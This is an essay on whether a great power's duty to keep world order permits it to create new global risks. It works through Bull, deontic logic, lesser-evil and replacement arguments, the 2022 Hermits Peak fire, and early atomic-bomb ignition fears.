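# Whether responsibility for world order permits a state to create new global risks

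## The claim that responsibility for order permits new risks

Great power responsibility is the idea that the strongest states owe duties to the rest of the world in return for their rank. A great power, in this sense, is a state of the first military rank that other states recognise as having special rights and duties, and its chief duty is to keep international order. Statesmen have thought in roughly these terms since the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, and the permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council reflect the same idea.

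The idea that a state is responsible for world order becomes awkward when that state also wants to build something dangerous. Suppose a government decides to develop a technology that could kill people in every country if things went badly. It admits the danger, but argues that because it is responsible for the world's stability and a less careful government is close to building the same thing, it has to build it first. People have argued this way for nuclear weapons, research on dangerous germs and, more recently, the most capable AI systems. Most of the people the government would endanger are not its citizens. The United States, for example, has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so an American government that took such a risk would also be deciding for the other 96 per cent.

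The licence claim is that a state's special responsibility for order permits it to impose risks that would otherwise be impermissible. The opposing constraint claim is that the same responsibility forbids or limits the imposing of new risks. Both sides accept that great powers have special duties.

### Bull on order and the great powers

The standard account of these duties comes from Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations at Oxford who also advised the British government on arms control. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull used "order" to mean a pattern of relations among states that sustains certain basic goals: the survival of the society of states, the independence of its members, peace, limits on violence, the keeping of agreements and stable possession of property. He ranked peace below the survival of the states system and the independence of states, and he knew that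 great powers had fought wars, and even partitioned small countries, in the name of the balance of power. Someone who puts order first may therefore accept considerable danger to preserve it. This supports the claim that responsibility for order permits new risks. But a technology that could destroy every state at once threatens the survival of the society of states, the goal Bull ranked highest.

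Morris's *From 'Peace by Dictation' to International Organisation* sets out the three parts of Bull's definition of a great power. Great powers form a club of states comparable in status, they stand in the front rank of military strength, and both other states and their own leaders and peoples believe them to have "certain special rights and duties". The last part separates a great power from a merely strong state, and a state cannot satisfy it just by declaring that it has those rights and duties. Loke's *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility* describes this arrangement as largely transactional, because others can contest the privileges of a power that does its job badly.

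The book's ninth chapter, *The Great Powers and International Order*, lists six tasks for great powers. They preserve the general balance of power, meaning a spread of strength that lets no single state dictate to the rest. They avoid and control crises, and they limit wars. They also use their local preponderance over weaker neighbours, agree on spheres of influence, and act together as a concert or joint directorate. Astrov (2016), in *Great Power Management*, points out that Bull puts two rather different activities under one heading, since great powers manage their relations with one another and also exploit their superiority over everyone else. Astrov thinks the second is hard to tell apart from ordinary domination. Bull offered the list only as an account of roles that great powers "can, and sometimes do, play".

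None of the six tasks is to invent new weapons. The claim that responsibility for order permits new risks starts from the first task, preserving the balance. If a rival is about to acquire something that would let it dictate to other states, a state with a duty to preserve the balance seems to have a duty to acquire it too.

This is a fair reading of Bull, but it doesn't support the claim that "we must be first". A balance needs at least two sides, so a duty to maintain it is a reason to match a rival but a poor reason to seek a lead. Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations*, recalls that Bull enraged many Americans by repeating that only the Soviet Union could balance the power of the United States. Bull had also worked out, as early as 1961, that mutual nuclear deterrence is stable when neither side can disarm the other by striking first or shield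 its own people and industry. On that analysis, some new weapons upset the balance that their builders cite to justify them. Bull opposed missile defences for this sort of reason, expecting them to drive the arms race on as each side worked to restore the advantage of attack.

Later writers have expanded the responsibilities of great powers. *Contemporary Great Power Relations* includes leadership on collective problems that threaten international society as a whole, and *Great power management in international society* traces great power management as ideas of security expand beyond the traditional ones. A government may use this wider duty to argue that it can only lead on a dangerous technology if it has the technology. Its critics can reply that it is adding to the problems it has a duty to reduce.

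### "The Great Irresponsibles?"

In 1939, the British scholar Alfred Zimmern hoped that a sense of moral responsibility would one day transform power so thoroughly that the world would have "Great Responsibles" instead of Great Powers. The title of Bull's 1980 essay, "The Great Irresponsibles? The United States, the Soviet Union and World Order", reads like a reply.

Bull judged both superpowers badly suited to the role. In Hoffmann's summary of the charges, the United States had a peculiar past and a habit of preaching its own vision to others, while both countries depended too little on the world economy and had the self-absorption of very large societies. Bull also accused both of instinctively believing that good intentions can cancel the menace of superior power. This last charge bears directly on the licence claim, because a government that says the world is safer if *it* builds the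 dangerous thing is usually relying on its own good intentions, which people outside the country have to take on trust.

Bull was judging two states as détente was collapsing, and he did not conclude that the great-power role itself was a fraud. He looked for a better candidate and settled on Western Europe, which, as Hoffmann observes, lacked the capacity and the will. The essay therefore undermines the assumption that a state with great-power rank is fulfilling its duties, but not the existence of those duties. A state that isn't fulfilling a duty is in a weak position to claim permissions under it.

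In lectures on justice three years later, Bull addressed the question of permission more directly. He thought that, without a world authority, particular states should first seek as wide a consensus as they can, and then act on that basis as local agents of a common good. But he warned that states are "notoriously self-serving", that others rightly suspect them when they claim to act for the whole international community, and that the pretence can itself threaten order.

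### Who assigns the duty

A special responsibility is a duty that falls on only some states because of their power, their role, their past conduct or an agreement. *Special Responsibilities* (2012), by Mlada Bukovansky and five colleagues, gives the fullest account of how states acquire such duties. The book argues that because states are equal in law but very unequal in strength, identical duties for everyone would leave large problems unsolved, while rule by the strongest would offend against legal equality. Special responsibilities are a compromise. States bargain over who should do more, and they keep arguing about it afterwards. The book follows this bargaining through nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance, where the grounds for assigning duties differ. In climate policy, for example, past emissions count as well as present wealth. A state's duties also depend partly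 on its peers, since they presuppose, in a line that Loke quotes, "a peer constituency from which the responsibilities are partly derived".

Other theorists put more weight on strength. The American realist Kenneth Waltz held that the most capable states take on special responsibilities because they have a big stake in the system, which makes the responsibility a kind of enlarged self-interest. If responsibility is only self-interest, it explains what great powers do but does not permit them to do it. Inis Claude and Robert Jackson, whom Morris discusses, also start from strength but add an obligation. Claude thinks that states whose power determines the condition of the world acquire a duty to look after it, and Jackson adds that they are accountable to other states for their behaviour and its consequences. Friedmann (2014) calls the equation of greatness with responsibility paradoxical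 if responsibility means accountability. A state that must answer to others has less freedom of decision than great powers have traditionally enjoyed.

The founding of the United Nations shows both tendencies. Franklin Roosevelt first envisaged a post-war peace dictated by the great powers. Morris argues that between 1941 and 1944 American, British and Soviet planners came to see, in varying degrees, that they could not keep the peace through their own strength and agreement alone, and that they also needed other states to recognise their leadership. *Great Powers in World Politics* recounts how a group of states under the Australian foreign minister H. V. Evatt tried and failed to limit the great powers' veto at San Francisco in 1945. The smaller states signed the Charter anyway. In Article 24, the members "confer" primary responsibility for peace and security on the Security Council and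 agree that it acts on their behalf. Because the Council must act together and within the purposes of the Charter, this grant does not entitle a permanent member to act alone by citing its responsibility for world order.

Consent of this kind may be thin. The British foreign secretary Castlereagh said frankly that consulting the smaller states at Vienna would give the great powers "a sort of sanction" for what they had decided to do in any case (quoted in Astrov). Mayall (2004), in *Between Anarchy and Community in International Relations*, sets out the familiar argument that any order the powerful impose will come at the expense of the weak whenever their interests clash. Mayall finds this too quick, since "order" and "justice" have no fixed meaning, but also remarks that the view from Cairo, New Delhi or Port-au-Prince will differ from the view from Washington or Moscow. Loke analyses responsibility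 by asking who bears it, to whom, for what, and why. Defenders of the licence claim tend to say a great deal about what the responsibility is for, but very little about whom the state owes it to.

### Duty, permission and the right to make others pay

Much of the appeal of the licence claim comes from confusing three ideas that moral and legal philosophers distinguish. A duty is something an agent must do. A permission is the absence of a duty not to do something, so the agent does no wrong by doing it. A right to impose a burden on others is stronger than a permission, because it gives them a duty to accept the burden, and they wrong the agent if they resist.

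A fire crew with a duty to stop a wildfire moving towards a town may have permission to burn a strip of a farmer's field to deprive the fire of fuel. The duty alone does not give the crew that permission. Where fire crews have such powers, a law usually grants and limits them. The duty also does not settle whether the farmer must stand aside or whether the crew's employer owes compensation afterwards.

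A great power with a duty to keep order is in the position the crew would be in without the law. Its duty may not include permission to create new risks. Even with permission, it may lack the right to create them, in which case other states could properly object, obstruct the project or demand compensation, though the state did no wrong in starting it.

### Inherited and new dangers

Risk imposition means exposing others to a chance of harm by one's own act, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who races through a village at night and hits nobody has still imposed a risk on the people who live there. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 800,000 deaths, but global risks are easy to overlook because the most likely result is often that nothing happens.

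The fire crew is dealing with an inherited danger, one that already exists at the time of the decision, so every option carries some of it, including walking away. If a crew instead set fire to a dry forest where nothing was burning, it would create a new danger, one that would not exist, or not yet, without the act. The crew might offer the excuse that a careless neighbour was likely to start the fire next week and would have managed it worse. This is a version of the replacement argument, which holds that an act is permissible because someone worse would do it otherwise.

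The replacement argument in effect treats a new danger as if it were an inherited one. Whether building a technology first reduces the danger depends on how likely a rival is to build it. Suppose the rival's version would carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and one's own 6 per cent, and assume, in the argument's favour, that building first stops the rival altogether. If the rival is certain to build, going first cuts the danger from 10 per cent to 6. If the rival has only an even chance of building, going first raises the danger from 5 per cent to 6. In general, going first makes the world safer only if *s* is less than *q* × *r*, where *q* is the chance that the rival builds, *r* is the risk of its version and *s* is the risk of one's own. An inherited danger requires no guess about *q*, because it already exists.

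Many real decisions both manage an inherited danger and create a new one. A government that replaces ageing nuclear missiles with similar ones is managing an inherited danger. If each new missile carries several warheads that can strike separate targets, the government also gives its adversary a new reason to fear a disarming first strike. Bull worried about this type of weapon. It is sensible to divide such a decision into parts and ask, for each part, what danger would remain without it. The origin of an inherited danger also matters. A state that built the first weapons of some kind may owe more to the people they threaten than a state that found those weapons already in existence.

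### The two claims set out

The licence claim, written out in full, runs like this:

1. Great powers have a special responsibility to keep international order.
2. If this great power does not build the technology, another state will, and will use it worse or handle it less safely.
3. Building it first is the only way to protect order from that outcome, or much the least bad way.
4. The danger that the state creates by building is much smaller than the danger it averts.
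5. A state with a duty may use the means that the duty requires, even if they expose others to risks that it could not otherwise impose.
6. Therefore the state may build the technology and expose the world to the danger.

Speeches and memoranda usually leave the fifth premise implicit. Without it, premises 1 to 4 show at most that building would be useful for order. Whether the fifth premise is true is a question for moral theory.

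The constraint claim begins in nearly the same place:

1. Great powers have a special responsibility to keep international order, and they owe it to the other states.
2. Order includes the survival of those states, so a danger to all of them is a danger to order.
3. An agent with a duty to protect others from some kind of harm has a stronger reason than anyone else not to expose them to it.
4. Building the technology would create such a danger, and the other states have not accepted it.
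5. Therefore the responsibility forbids the state to build it, or permits it only within limits that the exposed states could accept.

This argument has weaknesses too. Its third premise gives a stronger reason to hold back, but not an absolute ban, and if a worse state really is about to build the technology, holding back may also fail the people the duty protects. It is also unclear what should count as "accepted". If all 193 UN members had to agree, nobody could do anything risky, including things that nearly everyone wants.

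If great powers have no special responsibilities, as a sceptic might argue, the licence claim fails. Its defender then has to fall back on self-defence, which any state can plead and which has nothing to do with world order. The constraint claim is weakened less, because every state still has an ordinary duty not to endanger other people.

Past and present cases can be used to test particular premises. The first atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb test the second premise of the licence claim, since American scientists and officials feared a German bomb in the first case and a Soviet one in the second, and historians can now compare those fears with what the rivals were doing. The nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands are an especially hard case for the fifth premise, that duty licenses imposing risk, because the United States administered the islands under a United Nations trusteeship and so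 owed specific duties to the people it exposed. Existing nuclear arsenals are the main case of an inherited danger, and they test whether the constraint claim can condemn creating a danger without also condemning everyone who has to live with it. Smallpox stocks are an inherited danger and engineered pathogens a new one, and both allow a fairly direct examination of the third premise, that the risky work is necessary. The race to transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, challenges every premise, and the states concerned have not yet made their decision.

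## When a duty permits risky means

The claim that responsibility for world order permits a state to create new global risks assumes that a state with a duty may use the means the duty requires, even if they endanger other people. Four main arguments could support this assumption. The first is that the permission follows logically from the duty. The second is that the danger is a lesser evil that prevents a much greater one. The third is that the state's role as a guardian of order gives it special powers. The fourth is that the people it endangers have agreed to the risk or get a fair return for bearing it.

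### The logic of necessary means

In everyday life the step from duty to means looks automatic. Someone who must be in Edinburgh by noon, and can only get there on the seven o'clock train, must take that train, and so may take it. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, has an exact version of this step. In the standard system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, an act is permissible if there is no obligation not to do it. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*", *k* for "the state keeps order" and *b* for "the state builds the dangerous technology". The argument then runs:

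1. O*k*. The state has a duty to keep order.
2. Necessarily, if *k* then *b*. The state can keep order only by building.
3. So O*b*. If fulfilling a duty necessarily involves something, that thing is also a duty. Logicians call this rule Inheritance.
4. So *b* is permissible. The system assumes that duties never conflict, so a duty to build rules out a duty not to build.

The standard system applies Inheritance only where *b* follows from *k* by logic alone, and no law of logic connects order with bombs, so the argument is not valid there. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently worked out a variant that also allows other kinds of necessity, and the argument is valid in that variant.

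But the same rules also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the state has a duty not to build, because building would endanger everyone. If it can keep order only by building, then in these circumstances it has no duty to keep order. The rules prove that three claims cannot all be true, but not which one is false: that the state must keep order, that it can do so only by building, and that it must not build. A defender of the licence claim rejects the third, and a critic can reject the first just as consistently.

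In some cases the critic is plainly right. A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and can save them only by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out the organs. Almost nobody thinks the surgeon's duty to the patients makes the killing permissible. The usual conclusion is that the surgeon has no duty to save them that way. The American philosopher Thomson (1990) calls the general rule the Sole-Means Principle: if the only way to do one thing is to do another, the first is permissible if and only if the second is. Pointing to an end is therefore not enough to show that a state may build something to achieve it, because if the only means is impermissible, so is the end.

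Inheritance also has some absurd consequences, the best known being the Good Samaritan paradox. Jones ought to help Smith, a robbery victim. Jones can't help a robbery victim unless there has been a robbery, so by Inheritance there ought to have been a robbery. Similarly, a state that has built a bomb ought to guard the bomb it has built. It can't do that unless it built one, so it ought to have built one. Some logicians keep the rule but say that the duty is conditional, so that Jones ought to help Smith if thieves have robbed him. That seems a reasonable repair. It applies to the bomb too, and then the duty to guard the bomb is no reason to have built it.

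The assumption that duties never conflict is doubtful too. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a duty to turn up, but if her child starts choking, she ought to go to the hospital instead. Philosophers call the lunch duty prima facie, meaning that it is real but a weightier duty can override it. The standard system is at best a logic of what someone ought to do once all such conflicts are settled. A great power's responsibility for order looks like a prima facie duty, because states also have duties not to endanger each other. It can support only a prima facie permission, which is much weaker than the permission the licence claim requires.

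A further problem is that governments usually propose to build something first, handle it carefully and share control of it later. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses a case of Michael Zimmerman's that has this structure. A man is invited to his former girlfriend's wedding. The best thing he could do is accept and behave well, and the worst is to accept and behave badly. He is able to behave well, but if he goes, he won't. "Possibilists" think he ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best course. "Actualists" deny this, because accepting would in fact lead to the worst outcome. If the actualists are right, a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do the first of them. A state might then have a duty to build *and* exercise restraint, but no duty to build, because it would not in fact exercise restraint. This seems the right result for outsiders,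 who have to live with what the state actually does even if it could have done better.

### The lesser evil

Many philosophers who deny that only outcomes matter still think that preventing a great enough harm can justify infringing someone's rights. In the standard example, a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one. This kind of lesser-evil justification requires that the harm prevented be much greater than the harm done, and that there be no less harmful way to prevent it. How likely the act is to work also matters. Philosophers disagree about whether the bystander is required to turn the trolley or only permitted to.

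Smaller emergencies have the same structure. In Thomson's example, B's child falls ill, the quickest way to hospital is across a corner of A's land, and there is no time to ask. B may cross, and it would be appalling for A to threaten to shoot, but B must pay for any damage. Similarly, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), an American court held that a shipowner had acted prudently in keeping its ship tied to a dock during a storm, but still owed the dock owner compensation for the damage the ship caused. So a lesser-evil justification can give someone a right to cross another person's land, and even a right that the owner stand aside, without removing the duty to compensate the owner.

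Kamm (2024) raises a case on the scale of a state's decisions, in which someone could redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town with few people in it. This might be permissible even if it would be wrong to kill people in some other way to stop the threat. As with the trolley, the threat already exists and the agent only changes where it goes. A government that builds a new weapon because a rival might build one creates a second threat in the hope of stopping the first. The trolley case is therefore a fairly good model for managing an inherited danger, but a bad model for creating a new one.

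The bystander also knows exactly who will die in each case, which governments never know. Fried (2012), in *What does matter*, argues that principles drawn from trolley cases can't settle whether people may do socially useful things that put unidentified others at some risk. Fried thinks such conduct causes virtually all the harm people do to others outside crime. This is a problem for both defenders and critics of risky policies. Alexander, in *The Means Principle*, defends a ban on using other people's bodies, labour or property without their consent, even for good ends. The ban would cover a government that took other people's land for weapons tests. But a government that runs a dangerous laboratory on its own soil endangers foreigners without using them, so a critic of the laboratory needs a different argument.

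The best-known lesser-evil argument for states is in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer, an American political theorist, held that a government may override the immunity of civilians only in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be close and of an extraordinary kind, such as conquest by Nazi Germany, rather than an ordinary defeat. Walzer thought that Britain met these conditions for a time after the fall of France, when it was fighting Germany almost alone and could strike back only by bombing cities. By 1942, with the Soviet Union and the United States in the war, Britain in his view no longer met them, but the bombing continued, and most of the German civilians it killed died after that point. Walzer also insisted that leaders who override rights in an emergency are still guilty of doing so.

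The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill. In December 1939 he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to stop Germany from shipping iron ore along the coast. He argued that Britain was in effect acting for the League of Nations, and that "small nations must not tie our hands" when Britain was fighting for their freedom. This is very nearly the claim that a duty to protect world order permits risky means. But Britain was not close to defeat that winter, and Norway had not asked for this kind of protection.

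An advocate of building dangerous technology first can object that Walzer's test doesn't suit research. If a weapon takes five years to develop, a government that waits until the danger is close will start too late.

The objection is fair, since a rule about imminence that works for bomber attacks does not work for laboratory research. But without some imminence rule, almost any fear about a rival would count as an emergency. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether this is the last good chance to act. A government that could keep its options open through research alone would fail that test.

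### "Someone worse will do it"

The replacement argument is a special case of the lesser evil. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George, a chemist with young children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will advance the research faster. Anyone who counts only outcomes will tell George to take the job. Williams thought this verdict wrong, or at least much too quick, because it treats George's own projects and convictions as just one more item in the sum, and makes him as responsible for what the other man would do as for what he does himself.

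American advocates of the hydrogen bomb made the same argument about the Soviet Union that George's colleague made about the zealot. But George keeps the zealot out by taking the job, because there is only one. A state that builds a weapon does not usually keep its rival from building one, and may give the rival a reason to hurry. The rival can also use the same argument. If two governments each build the weapon because they expect the other to, both predictions come true and neither government has kept the other from building it.

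Jonathan Glover examined this family of excuses in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He was more willing than Williams to judge acts by their results, but he thought that people who use the excuse often count the results badly. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have qualms, so each takes one bean from every villager instead. The villagers go hungry again, but each bandit can say he made no perceptible difference to anyone, because nobody can notice the loss of one bean. The excuse is no better when it comes from states or laboratories that each add a little to a global danger.

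The replacement argument works when the odds actually favour going first, but the government that wants to build usually estimates those odds itself.

### The authority of a guardian

Some people may do things because of their jobs that others may not. A judge, for example, may send a man to prison. Perhaps a state responsible for international order has similar special powers.

Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) argues at length against this way of thinking. One of its main examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and then beheaded him and a great many others for successive revolutionary governments. Sanson could say throughout that he was only doing an executioner's job. Applbaum argues that a role can't ordinarily make it permissible to treat other people in ways that would otherwise be wrong. A judge's power to imprison a defendant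 comes from whatever makes the legal system legitimate for that defendant, and the title of judge adds nothing to it. People outside an institution, who neither accepted it nor benefit from it, have no reason to put up with harm because the person causing it holds an office. Most people whom a great power might endanger are outsiders in this sense.

Fiduciary theories of the state place more weight on roles. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or guardian, holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer, argued in 2013 that sovereign states are trustees of humanity as well as of their own citizens. In his view, states may often put their citizens first, but they must at least consider the foreigners their decisions affect and give them a hearing. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent likewise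 treat international law as a set of limits on power that states hold in trust.

On this view a great power, like a trustee, has some discretion to take risks. Trustees invest other people's money, and a trustee who kept it all in cash would be a bad one. But trustees also have duties of prudence and loyalty. Prudence normally includes spreading the risk, so a trustee who stakes the whole fund on one venture is in breach even if the venture looks profitable. Loyalty forbids using the position for private gain. A state that gains military or commercial supremacy from a technology, while the whole world shares the danger, has the kind of conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty is meant to prevent.

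Trust law limits a trustee's use of the replacement argument, "if we don't take it, somebody else will". In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a London-area market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. Anyone else could have taken it, and the child was no worse off than if a stranger had. The Lord Chancellor still made the trustee hand it over. He admitted that it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person who could not have the lease, but thought that few leases would be renewed for children if trustees could profit from a refusal. By the same reasoning, a state that claims to act for everyone has less freedom than an ordinary state to use the replacement argument.

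The analogy is weak because a trustee is normally appointed, and nobody appointed the great powers as guardians of humanity, except for the limited and collective grant of authority in the UN Charter. English law calls a person who takes charge of a trust without authority a trustee *de son tort* ("by his own wrong"). Such a person has the same duties as a properly appointed trustee but gains no right to continue in the role. A government that appoints itself guardian of the world may be in much the same position.

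### Consent and fair exchange

Consent from the people at risk would remove most of the moral problem, but strictly requiring it would forbid almost everything. Someone who makes toast slightly raises the chance that the neighbours will die in a fire, and does so without their consent. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), considers two solutions. One is to set a threshold, so that only larger risks violate anyone's rights. The other is to allow rights to be overridden but require compensation whenever they are. Holm finds serious practical difficulties in both, and thinks the problem may be fatal to a right against risk unless someone can say where the threshold lies. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suspects that the problem lies in the idea of risk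 rather than rights, and distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be.

Thresholds are particularly awkward for global dangers. Suppose anyone may expose anyone else to a one-in-a-million chance of death. A factory that gives each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying will almost certainly kill about 8,000 of them. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody will most likely kill no one, but it could end the human race. Each individual faces the same risk in both cases, so a threshold for individual risk permits both.

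Compensation raises a different problem. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why people shouldn't be free to do anything risky as long as they compensate their victims. Part of his answer was that if anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you afterward, you would be afraid even if nobody ever did it, and no one would compensate you for the fear. If a danger could kill everyone, there may also be nobody left to pay or receive compensation.

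Nozick held that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to those they restrict, as when they stop a person with epilepsy from driving. He had in mind ordinary activities that nearly everyone else may do, and didn't think anyone had to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on other people. Countries that ask a great power not to build an unprecedented weapon might owe it help with its security if building the weapon were like driving, but it seems closer to Russian roulette.

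The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson requires the whole system of risk-taking to be fair, rather than requiring consent to each risk. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) reports his view that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but nearly everyone gains from having roads. Contractualists, who ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, reach similar results. T. M. Scanlon allows risky projects if those responsible take enough care, because a stricter rule would burden everyone who benefits from such projects. Rahul Kumar argues on the same basis that a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian even if he misses her, because she was entitled to expect him to keep the risk within acceptable limits. For an entirely new technology,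 though, there are no settled limits, and a state can't justify the risk by appealing to a fair system that doesn't exist yet.

Maheshwari and Nyholm think that these accounts leave out power. Their main examples are residents of Chandler, Arizona, whose streets became a testing ground for self-driving cars, and cleaners whose employers sent them into offices during the COVID-19 pandemic without telling them that infected people had worked there. The cleaner they discuss did not catch the virus, but she still had a complaint, because her safety had depended on people who could expose her as they pleased and with impunity. Republican political theorists call this domination. Even a slave with a kind master is dominated, because the master could change his mind. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore add a condition to Hansson's: the system of risk-taking must not involve domination. Douglas, Lacey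 and Howard (2025) also combine the ethics of risk with republican theory in their account of AI risks.

Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of risk as domination explains well what is wrong with a great power asking the world to trust its good intentions. Even if the intentions are excellent, people in other countries remain at its mercy. The account does not rule out all risky action, because it treats the small domination in driving or throwing a frisbee in a park as a reason against these activities that other considerations can outweigh. It does not require unanimous consent, only that the people at risk have some part in the decision and some means to contest it. The difficulty for treating domination as a constraint is that if the great power holds back, a rival may build the technology and dominate everyone instead. Where some domination is unavoidable, it makes sense to prefer the arrangement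 that gives the exposed people the most control.

### Prescribed burns in New Mexico

A forest service is a clear example of an agency whose responsibility permits it to create new risks. Foresters light prescribed burns in chosen weather to clear the dead wood and undergrowth that would feed a bigger fire. Any such burn can escape, as one did in the Santa Fe National Forest in April 2022, when it became the Hermits Peak fire.

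The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) explains why foresters wanted a prescribed fire. Roughly a century of putting fires out had left the forest dense and prone to severe fires. About 17,000 people in and around Las Vegas, New Mexico, depend on Gallinas Creek for water. A wildfire in 2000 had burned only a small part of the watershed, but ash still turned up in the city's waterworks some 22 miles downstream.

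On the morning of 6 April the crew lit a test fire in a spot that wasn't typical of the area. At 12:34 they judged it a success and carried on. Their plan required relative humidity of at least 12 per cent, but the local forecast included lower values, and during the afternoon the humidity fell as low as 6 per cent. A lookout's humidity readings were too high. The one o'clock reading was 22 per cent, but the reviewers recalculated it as 11. When the humidity dropped below the limit, the crew did not switch from hourly to half-hourly readings, as they should have. They also kept lighting after clear signs that the fire was burning too fiercely, and by about half past four it had become a wildfire.

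That day's official statement, on InciWeb (2022), blamed "unexpected erratic winds". The reviewers concluded that the crew should have expected shifting winds in such rugged country. They found that staff had followed the approved plan but that conditions were much drier than anyone had recognised. The finding that staff followed the plan is hard to reconcile with the missed readings and the failure to stop. The state's governor, in the Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn* (2022), complained that officials had repeatedly re-approved a plan several years old without adjusting it. Hyden (2024), a critic of the agency, calls the burn reckless or negligent in *Forest Management*, saying that local people had warned against it and that there were red flag warnings (official alerts for dangerous fire weather)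 nearby. Such warnings were in force in other zones that day, but not in the crew's.

A second fire started from piles of logs that another crew had burned in the same district in January. The remains smouldered underground through several snowstorms and surfaced in April. The two fires merged into the largest in New Mexico's recorded history. They burned more than 341,000 acres and 903 structures, according to Wildfire Today's *US Forest Service to resume prescribed fires*. Floods off the burned slopes then killed at least three people and, according to *Wildfire Wednesdays #141*, filled the Las Vegas water supply with ash and debris, which the burn had been meant to prevent.

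On 20 May, Forest Service chief Randy Moore stopped all of the agency's prescribed burning nationwide. The pause lasted nearly four months. Lohmann lists several new conditions, including a requirement that administrators be present at every high-complexity burn. Congress set up a compensation fund with $2.5 billion in September 2022 and increased it to nearly $4 billion by the end of the year, but many residents waited a long time for their money.

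Despite all this, prescribed burning is still defensible, and the four arguments help to explain why. The foresters were managing a danger they had inherited, even though each burn adds a new one, because leaving the forest alone would have meant waiting for lightning or a campfire to start a worse fire. The people at risk from the burn were also largely the people it was supposed to protect, as Hansson's test requires, and the city belonged to a council that helped to shape the project. The Forest Service acts under laws that voters' representatives can change. Outsiders can check what a crew did against the Service's written limits, such as the 12 per cent rule, and the Service has somebody with the authority to halt the whole programme.

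The scale of the possible loss also matters. When Moore announced the pause, he said that 99.84 per cent of prescribed fires go as planned, which means about one in 600 escapes. The agency can know this figure only because it has carried out thousands of burns and survived the failures. After a burn goes wrong, people can investigate it, the treasury can pay the victims, and crews can do better in other forests. A state that risks the whole world for the first time has no such record and may not be able to try again if it fails.

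These conditions justify the practice, but not every burn. The crew on 6 April was outside its own limits for at least an hour. The reviewers traced this partly to the agency's sense of mission. Washington wanted far more land treated, the district was trying to catch up after two years of delays, and staff felt pressure to "accomplish the mission" while a crew was available and the weather looked good enough. The duty to protect people from fire, which was the reason for burning at all, was also part of why the crew took more risk than the plan allowed.

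## The first atomic and hydrogen bombs

Between 1942 and 1954 the United States built the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb. American leaders justified each partly on the grounds that a rival might build one, and President Harry Truman described possession of the atomic bomb as a duty to the rest of the world. Enough American and Soviet records are now open to check some of the predictions behind those decisions.

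### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to his colleague Edward Teller that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The next summer J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to think about bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller raised the possibility that a bomb able to ignite fusion fuel might also ignite the nitrogen that makes up most of the air and the hydrogen in seawater.

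Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday by a lake. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton drove him to the shore to talk in secret. Compton later said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Bethe soon worked out that ignition wouldn't happen, and told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that the idea had never worried him. Hours before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first atomic explosion, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), this annoyed General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves.

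The best-known written calculation is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after Trinity. They reasoned that a nuclear reaction could spread through air only if each newly heated region produced energy faster than it lost it. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would produce energy, but hot electrons would radiate it away, and most of the radiation would escape because air is transparent. They deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that two nuclei reacted whenever they touched.

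Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. They came closest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. By the paper's calculations, a bomb would have to burn some 1,500 tonnes of fissile material with perfect efficiency to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the Trinity bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. As the hot region grew, its radiation would also drain more energy from the electrons through Compton scattering, which would stop the reaction.

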